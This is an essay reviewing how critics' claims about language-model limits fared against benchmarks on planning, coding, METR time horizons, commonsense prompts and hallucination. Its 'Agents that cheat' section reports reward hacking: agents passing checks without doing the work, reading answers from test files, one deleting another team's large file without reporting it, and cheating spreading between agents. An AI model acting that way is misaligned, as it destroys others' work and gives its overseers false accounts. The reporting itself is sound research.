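Voting works only if the calls do not all make the same mistake. A few moves took many more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggested that the calls' errors on those moves were related. The system reduced the risk of shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

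The result shows that a system made of error-prone token predictors can complete a million steps. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into moves small enough to vote on. Programming tasks seldom come with a strategy or ready-made small steps, and two good solutions may have no line in common, which makes voting harder.

### Stacking blocks

LeCun also wrote in his 2024 slides that language models cannot plan their answers. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University had been testing planning since 2022 with *PlanBench*, a set of problems based mainly on a toy world of blocks. The model must plan how to rearrange the blocks into given stacks, moving one block at a time and lifting only blocks with nothing on top. A program checks whether the plan follows the rules and reaches the goal.

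Most of the problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in eight moves or fewer. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the models GPT-3 and BLOOM did poorly, while people scored 78% in a preliminary trial. GPT-4 later solved about a third of the problems.

A model might solve such problems by recalling similar ones, since textbooks have used stacks of blocks for decades. The researchers therefore wrote a disguised version that keeps the rules and replaces the words. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) prints an example, in which "object a craves object b" means that block a is on block b, "planet object c" means that c is on the table, and "province object a" means that nothing is on a. The player starts with a on b, b on c, and d on the table beside them, and has to put a on d and c on a. The four actions have new names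 too:

| Step | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack a from b | Feast a from b |
| 2 | Stack a on d | Overcome a from d |
| 3 | Unstack b from c | Feast b from c |
| 4 | Put down b | Succumb b |
| 5 | Pick up c | Attack c |
| 6 | Stack c on a | Overcome c from a |

A classical planner, a program that searches through possible actions, solves both versions with equal ease because the meanings of the words don't affect its search. GPT-4 and other models of its time solved almost none of the disguised problems. Even an explicit translation back into blocks helped GPT-4 only a little. These models clearly depended on familiar wording, as Marcus and Davis had argued about GPT-3.

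In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved about 98% of the ordinary problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), by the same group that ran the earlier tests, reports that it solved 41.6% of the disguised ones after seeing one example, and 37.3% when random names replaced the words. A model could not get such scores by recalling familiar sentences about blocks, but the drop from 98% shows that familiar wording still helped a great deal. The classical planner solved all 600 problems in each set, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1 took one to two minutes.

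o1 is now two years old. In November 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Disguising the words still lowered its score, though less than it had for earlier models. The claim that language models cannot plan was close to the truth in 2022 and is now false, at least for problems of this kind. The claim that they plan less reliably when the words are unfamiliar has held up better.

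### From short functions to real software

Coding was an early sign that models could do useful work as well as write fluent text. In July 2021 OpenAI published HumanEval, a test in which models write 164 short Python functions from descriptions. GPT-3 solved none of the problems. Codex, a similar model trained further on code, solved 28.8% on the first attempt, and GPT-4 solved 67% in March 2023. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one working solution for 70% of the problems, so even a weak model was useful to someone who could test its answers.

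Writing a short function is a small part of a programmer's job. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere published SWE-bench in October 2023 with 2,294 real problems that users had reported in Python projects. A model has to find the relevant part of a large collection of files and change it so that the project's tests pass. Claude 2, the best of the models first tested, solved about 2%. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that people had screened for fairness. The screened set is easier, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

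Much of the improvement came from turning models into agents. An agent can search the files, try a change, run the tests and try again, so it can find and fix many of its errors. Because it can run a program to see what it does, it also has less need to predict the result from the code alone, as Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment required.

High scores on SWE-bench overstate what agents can do on new problems. The benchmark uses bugs that software projects have already fixed, so an agent with access to newer versions of the code can look up the answer, as the US standards agency NIST warned. A change can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers rejected half of the passing changes for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

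### From one hour to 27

The evaluation organisation METR measures the progress of AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, after timing people with relevant experience on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

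| Model | Reported | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | March 2025 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

METR (2026) calculated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. The 27-hour figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set of harder tasks and found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

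In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative. The November figure is only slightly above that forecast, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

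The exact lengths are uncertain. METR had few very long tasks in its older set, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks of 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the recent growth is in the harder range.

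LeCun's formula allows for such growth. If it held, a model would have an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps, so halving e through training or better error correction would double the horizon. The increase from 1 hour to 27 would require a 27-fold reduction in lasting errors. LeCun was right that e never reaches zero, but a model can still do useful work when e is above zero.

### What a 50% success rate hides

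A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on about half of tasks of that length, and few people would hire a programmer who failed that often. If LeCun's formula described the errors correctly, the same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a single faulty task could distort the result.

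An agent with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is further evidence against the assumption that every step is equally risky. It also means that running the agent again will not help with many of its failures, and that a user who knows which tasks suit it can expect a success rate much higher than 50%.

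METR timed people who were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests.

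In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google about their own employees' use of AI. Naam concluded that at an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. One projection gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam put this at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes.

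Naam's comparison uses projections from other test scores, not horizons that METR measured. Some requests inside the companies may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But METR's own results on messy work point in the same direction. A model that can often complete a well-defined task of a day or more may still fail at more than one in five short requests in an ordinary workplace.

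### Connecting a model to other programs

Marcus had predicted that nobody would be able to reliably connect GPT-4's output to other software. Such software needs exact formats (a single missing bracket can make a database reject a request), so a model that is merely good at imitating the format causes frequent failures.

Marcus was largely right about GPT-4 as OpenAI first released it. Companies built products on it straight away, and he mentioned one example, the tutoring organisation Khan Academy, in an article reprinted by Communications of the ACM. But when OpenAI later tested how well its models followed complicated formats, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 did so less than 40% of the time.

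OpenAI fixed this in August 2024 without having to make the model's predictions perfect. At each position, its software works out which tokens the format allows and sets the probability of all the others to zero before the next token is chosen. With this method, a version of GPT-4o followed the format in all of the company's tests. The method guarantees only the format, so a valid request for sales figures can still specify the wrong month.

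Marcus made the same prediction about GPT-5, and this time the part about connecting to other programs was wrong. Working as an agent in METR's tests, GPT-5 completed half of the tasks that take a person over two hours, which it could not have done if those connections had often failed. Marcus also meant that the results would be unreliable, and he has a stronger case there, since GPT-5 failed the other half.

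### Work that is hard to check

Developers can reward a model for code that passes its tests, but they have no comparable test for whether a research question is worth asking. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people the team had tested.

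Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, although two of the six lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model can fall short of this demanding standard and still save people time. But the results agree with what Marcus now says about the limits of progress where no program can check every step.

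They do not show that language models cannot learn such work. Models were also poor at mathematics until developers found a way to reward correct answers.

### Agents that cheat

Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan tests for it with 25 scenarios, which it runs several times for each model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which the user asks for more free space in a shared storage area. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

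Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each model cheated:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model and is not a fixed property of token prediction. Even a low rate matters to people who use agents constantly. If everyday tasks offered the same opportunities as Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

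Cheating also inflates test scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1%. Strict instructions that warned of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though they increased it in four models.

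LeCun's formula does not describe these failures, because an agent that finds the file with the answer has often carried out several steps correctly, towards the wrong goal. Lowering the error rate per step would not prevent this and might make the agent better at it. Users still end up with work they cannot trust, as Marcus predicted, but random slips and lack of skill have little to do with it.

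Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most also copied a cheat marked as rejected.

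Agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had previously seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Sinha and colleagues had found that models repeat errors from their own record, while these agents copied methods from another agent's record. Agents that check each other's work can catch mistakes that one agent would miss, but they can also learn to cheat from the work they check.

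## Everyday reasoning questions, repaired and unrepaired

Much of the early evidence against language models came from questions that any adult can answer. A critic would show that the newest model got one wrong and conclude that the model did not understand the situation. When other people tried the same questions on later models, most of the well-known failures had disappeared, but researchers can still find new ones. How much either fact proves depends on how people chose the questions.

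### The 157 tests

The largest early collection came from the tests behind Marcus and Davis's 2020 article on GPT-3. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, which covered biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers. The set has only about 80 distinct prompts, because they ran almost all of them both at temperature zero and with some randomness (Davis and Marcus, 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*).

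In one test of physical reasoning, a host wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. At temperature zero, GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. Another prompt described someone who had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and ended with a question about where the clothes were. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes."

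The successes need to be interpreted as carefully as the failures. In GPT-3's continuation of the juice story, a person dies after adding grape juice to cranberry juice and drinking it. Marcus and Davis also tried replacing the grape juice with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital each time, and they counted all three answers as successes. But a program that ended every such story in disaster would get the same four results. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Marcus and Davis failed an answer in which a diner without a spoon asks a neighbour to share one, on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant.

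They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and warned readers not to treat them as a score. They had written the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt the game handled well and did not record how many they dropped.

### Alexander's reruns

In June 2022 Scott Alexander tried some of Marcus's questions on a newer version of GPT-3. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* begins with nine prompts from a January 2020 article in which Marcus showed GPT-2 failing them. One prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another. GPT-2 gave the total as five, and the newer model gave it as three. Alexander counted between five and seven of the newer model's nine answers as correct, depending on how strictly they were graded.

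The newer model completed one of the disputed prompts, "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", with "Spanish". Marcus had marked the same answer wrong for GPT-2, since most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. Alexander replied that an American writing in English has no reason to mention speaking English, so Spanish is a sensible guess for the next word. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

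Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer model 4.5 points. In its completions, someone took the legs off the dining table, the clothes were at the dry cleaner's, and the thirsty person tasted the juice. It got half a point for the prompt about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, because it noted that this is not normally appropriate but then suggested excuses. Alexander expected later models to fix most such mistakes within a year or two. He did not think this proved Marcus wrong about intelligence, and wrote that ELIZA would still not be intelligent if someone upgraded it to stop greeting people in the middle of a conversation.

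Marcus replied that Davis had rerun the whole set and found a much smaller improvement. The newer model gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some old mistakes, but it also got some questions wrong that the older one had got right. Davis pointed out that Alexander could not have noticed these new errors because he had retested only the questions the older model had got wrong.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If someone collects the questions it fails once and asks them again, it will get about half of them right without having improved. The 2020 records show that something like this affected Alexander's six prompts. For the table prompt, GPT-3's answer at temperature zero was to saw the door in half, but at the random setting it said that the host would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. For the prompt about stirring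 lemonade with a cigarette, its continuation drifted to the founding of a cremation association at the random setting but was sensible at temperature zero. So the original GPT-3 had already given an acceptable answer to two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly repaired.

Davis also found new failures quickly. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again and instructed the model to think step by step. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, since a new cow had to be born. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) called his later examples "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten versions of one story that GPT-3 got right.

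Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would still find many failures in GPT-4, though he allowed that glaring ones might be rarer and require longer prompts. He was right that people would find easy questions GPT-4 got wrong, as the cipher experiments below show. But later models kept getting more of the original examples right. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later told Marcus that newer models handled his GPT-2 examples perfectly.

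### The bet with Vitor

Alexander's article also discussed a bet on image models. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. A reader called Vitor thought this showed that DALL-E 2 lacked "an actual internal world model" and bet $100 that the problem would persist beyond June 1, 2025.

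Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. The best available model would draw ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, showing a woman and, perched on her shoulder, a raven that holds a key in its beak. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

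| Date | Model | Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, after counting three successes, but withdrew the claim when professional raters accepted only one. The writer Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed the win in 2025. The test was fairly lenient because it allowed ten attempts at each prompt, and a model that gets a prompt right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one good image. But ChatGPT got all five prompts right on the first try.

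The model still failed Alexander's harder prompt for a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder carrying a key in its mouth. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered such combinations. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also noted that the prompts in the bet had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

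The result is stronger evidence against Vitor's reason for betting than against Marcus's forecast. Vitor had considered the problem about as hard as AI in general, but models solved his examples within three years. Marcus's forecast still has a year left.

### A table, a stubborn man, fried eggs and a bear

Other critics each picked an example of something models would never learn, or would probably get wrong. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object obviously moves with it. He believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that just a year after LeCun's remark, GPT-4 could easily reason about such physical interactions.

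OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images, so its success does not prove that text was enough. But LeCun's premise was already doubtful, because people write about carrying drinks on trays, earthquakes shaking plates off shelves, and whipping a tablecloth out from under dishes. Such passages even cover the exception, that an object stays behind if the surface under it moves too abruptly.

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull gave the example "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is too stubborn for others to reason with. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be the one talking. They thought a program might take the first sentence to mean that John will not talk to someone or other, because removing "an apple" from "John ate an apple" leaves a sentence that means John ate something or other. When readers tried the example on ChatGPT in March 2023, it correctly explained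 that John is hard to reason with. The error was therefore not inevitable, but the sentence is a poor test of grammar because Chomsky had used it since the 1980s and ChatGPT's training text probably contained explanations of it. Unfamiliar sentences with the same structure would be a better test.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, reported asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions in a June 2022 article in The Economist. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered toast and fruit. It also gave a record time for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because they showed no sign that GPT-3 recognized the questions as nonsense.

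A LessWrong user soon found that GPT-3 could often tell nonsense from real questions if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would also dismiss unusual questions that made sense, so he ran an experiment to find out. Early versions of ChatGPT still sometimes named a record holder for crossing the English Channel on foot, but later chatbots usually point out that nobody can walk across it and that eggs do not eat.

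Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In a podcast interview in mid-2023, he said that his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing, and that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He was responding to the systems' general progress rather than to improved answers to questions about eggs. In The Atlantic that July, he still criticised GPT-4 for a hollow imitation of his own writing.

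In the bear prompt, from Bender and Koller's octopus story, someone attacked by a bear asks what to do with some sticks. Chatbots now give the usual advice for hikers, such as not to run and to hold up the sticks to look bigger. Their answers don't test the claim about the octopus, because it had only the messages between two castaways to learn from, while chatbots have learned from a great deal of writing about bears. But researchers can no longer use this prompt to expose a language model's failings, as Bender and Koller did with GPT-2.

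### When the right answer is improbable

Some failures have outlasted these, including a kind that researchers predicted from the way language models are trained. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a program trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

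One such task is rot-13, a cipher people use online to hide spoilers. It moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has exactly one solution, and someone who knows the rule can decode nonsense as easily as ordinary sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of sentences made of jumbled, unlikely words.

Its mistakes suggest why. When the correct solution was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 ended the sentence with "own". In another sentence it turned "otters" into "others". McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with a rule of probability theory:

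P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so that the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 18 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" after "a bridge of their", the combined odds are about 56 to 1 for "own", and the model will nearly always get the word wrong. If it knew the cipher well enough for the letters to favour "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the odds would be 10 to 1 for the right word. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model calculates these quantities separately, only that its answers should show the same bias.

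They also predicted that models would do worse at rare tasks than at equally simple common ones. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention far less often. With numbers, where the two orders are mentioned about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%. It correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, about a third of the time. When the researchers changed the calculation to 7/5 and 31, it scored zero.

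This is among the best evidence for taking the autocomplete description seriously, because McCoy and colleagues used it to predict, before running the tests, where a capable model would fail. They predicted only that some tasks would be harder for language models than others, not that the models could not do them. They used simple prompts and noted that asking a model to work step by step could raise its accuracy.

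A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, so its worst result was close to GPT-4's best. It was also almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task on which earlier models did much worse than when using the first letters.

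The bias had shrunk but not disappeared. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was again much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used more tokens on sentences with improbable solutions. In planning tests in November 2025, disguised words still lowered GPT-5's score, which suggests that later models still depended to some extent on familiar text. An agent that can run code can avoid the cipher problem with a short program, which decodes sensible and jumbled sentences equally well.

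Extra reasoning can greatly reduce errors in counting letters. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 correctly counted a string of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a string of 29, a number that appears less often in text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting test with six newer models and five items. Overall, the models were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Two Claude models made no mistakes in 500 attempts, with or without reasoning.

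### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark to measure how consistently models correctly answer questions that people find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

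The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models several times on each prompt. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%, and the lowest score among the models in the paper's main chart was 18.6%.

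Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The lower figure is still the one that matters to someone who wants to leave a routine task to a model. The five best models solved every family when Kelly and colleagues counted success in any of several attempts. These models therefore sometimes failed at things they could do on other attempts, which is close to what Marcus and Davis had said about GPT-3 and the rewording of the juice problem.

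The errors have mostly shifted to visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many prompts contain pictures, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Only 16 of the 544 prompts are about common sense and basic physics, and eight are about causes and hypothetical situations, the subjects of many of the 2020 tests. The visual errors could support Browning and LeCun's view that much knowledge is not in words, but they do not show what training on text alone leaves out, because these models also learned from images.

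### Choosing questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This removed questions that could no longer distinguish between models, but it also means the scores do not measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general. If each model gets a question right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 64%, so the question would probably pass the filter even though it is easy for all of them. A question they all get right 99% of the time would still pass 18% of the time.

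The selection also complicates comparisons over time. The panel included smaller, cheaper models, and Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in May and June 2026. Newer models may do well partly because they are better and partly because some of the original errors happened by chance, as in Alexander's reruns. Results on questions chosen this way overstate both how common a model's failures were at first and how fast they disappeared.

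Ordinary benchmarks can have the opposite bias. Someone who tested GPT-4's decoding only on sentences from newspapers would have seen the 51% accuracy but missed the 13% accuracy on jumbled sentences, which hardly ever appear in newspapers. McCoy and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult tasks, but this does not undermine their main finding, because they compared probable and improbable answers under the same conditions and task difficulty affected both.

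Whether it is fair to search for failures depends on the claim being tested. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, a representative of the ARC Prize, which runs a contest in abstract puzzles, says that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI cannot. By that standard, one good counterexample shows that AGI has not arrived, however long it took to find. But estimating how often a chatbot will get everyday questions wrong requires a representative sample of such questions, which neither Marcus and Davis nor Alexander had.

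The effort needed to find a failure is also informative. Marcus and Davis kept no record of the prompts they discarded in 2020, but in 2025 Marcus said it had taken him less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures in ChatGPT's images. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google contest to find failures on November 24. The contest offers $50,000 in prizes over three weeks for tasks that the best models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). If contestants also record their unsuccessful attempts, others could estimate how rare such tasks have become.

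## Fabricated statements and misplaced trust

A chatbot's mistakes are more dangerous when readers cannot easily check them. In 2021, Bender and colleagues predicted that readers would mistake a model's text for the words of someone accountable for its truth, that people with no interest in the truth would produce such text in bulk, and that errors would go unnoticed because the text read well. As an example of the last risk, they cited a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Their warnings about energy use and undocumented training data do not depend on the text being fluent.

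### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A model can learn a rule for adding numbers, but no rule connects a person's name to their birthday, so the model must have read the date. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often it won't have. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to an unlisted species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays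 the text never gives.

A base model imitates writers who state birthdays without hesitation, so it does the same even when it is guessing, and a guessed date is right about once in 365 times. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in that text.

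Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using an odd definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version defines truth only by the training source, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as fabricating whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia. Even a correct new proof would count as a fabrication. The 2025 version avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors.

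Neither version depends on predicting one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that any system fitted closely to the distribution of text would make such errors. Critics who called language models autocomplete were right to expect fabrications, but word-by-word prediction is not the main cause.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that fabrication can be avoided once developers go beyond a base model. For example, a program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki accepts that some fabrication is inevitable in theory, but argues that this cannot explain the errors people see in practice.

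### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and deducting points for errors. If t is the required confidence and p is the probability that the answer is right, then

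penalty for an error = t / (1 − t)

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a required confidence of 90%, the penalty is 9 points:

| Chance that the best guess is right | Expected score, usual scoring | Expected score, 9-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −8.97 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −3.00 | 0 |
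| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

The usual scoring of factual tests counts only correct answers, which can hide large differences in how often models are wrong. In OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini without web search answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Under the usual scoring, o4-mini scores two points higher. With a one-point penalty for each error, it would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

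These results are weaker evidence that scoring causes fabrication, because developers decide what to reward during training and can penalise wrong answers regardless of how public tests are scored.

### Falling rates and missed forecasts

Web search helps with rare facts because the model no longer has to remember them. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, while a version with search answered 90% correctly. Newer models also did better than older ones when both could search. In August 2025, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 22% of o3's answers to typical ChatGPT requests, and in 4.8% of GPT-5's answers when it reasoned before answering.

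A model that uses search can still find the right document and misreport it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering fabricated 17% to 33% of the time.

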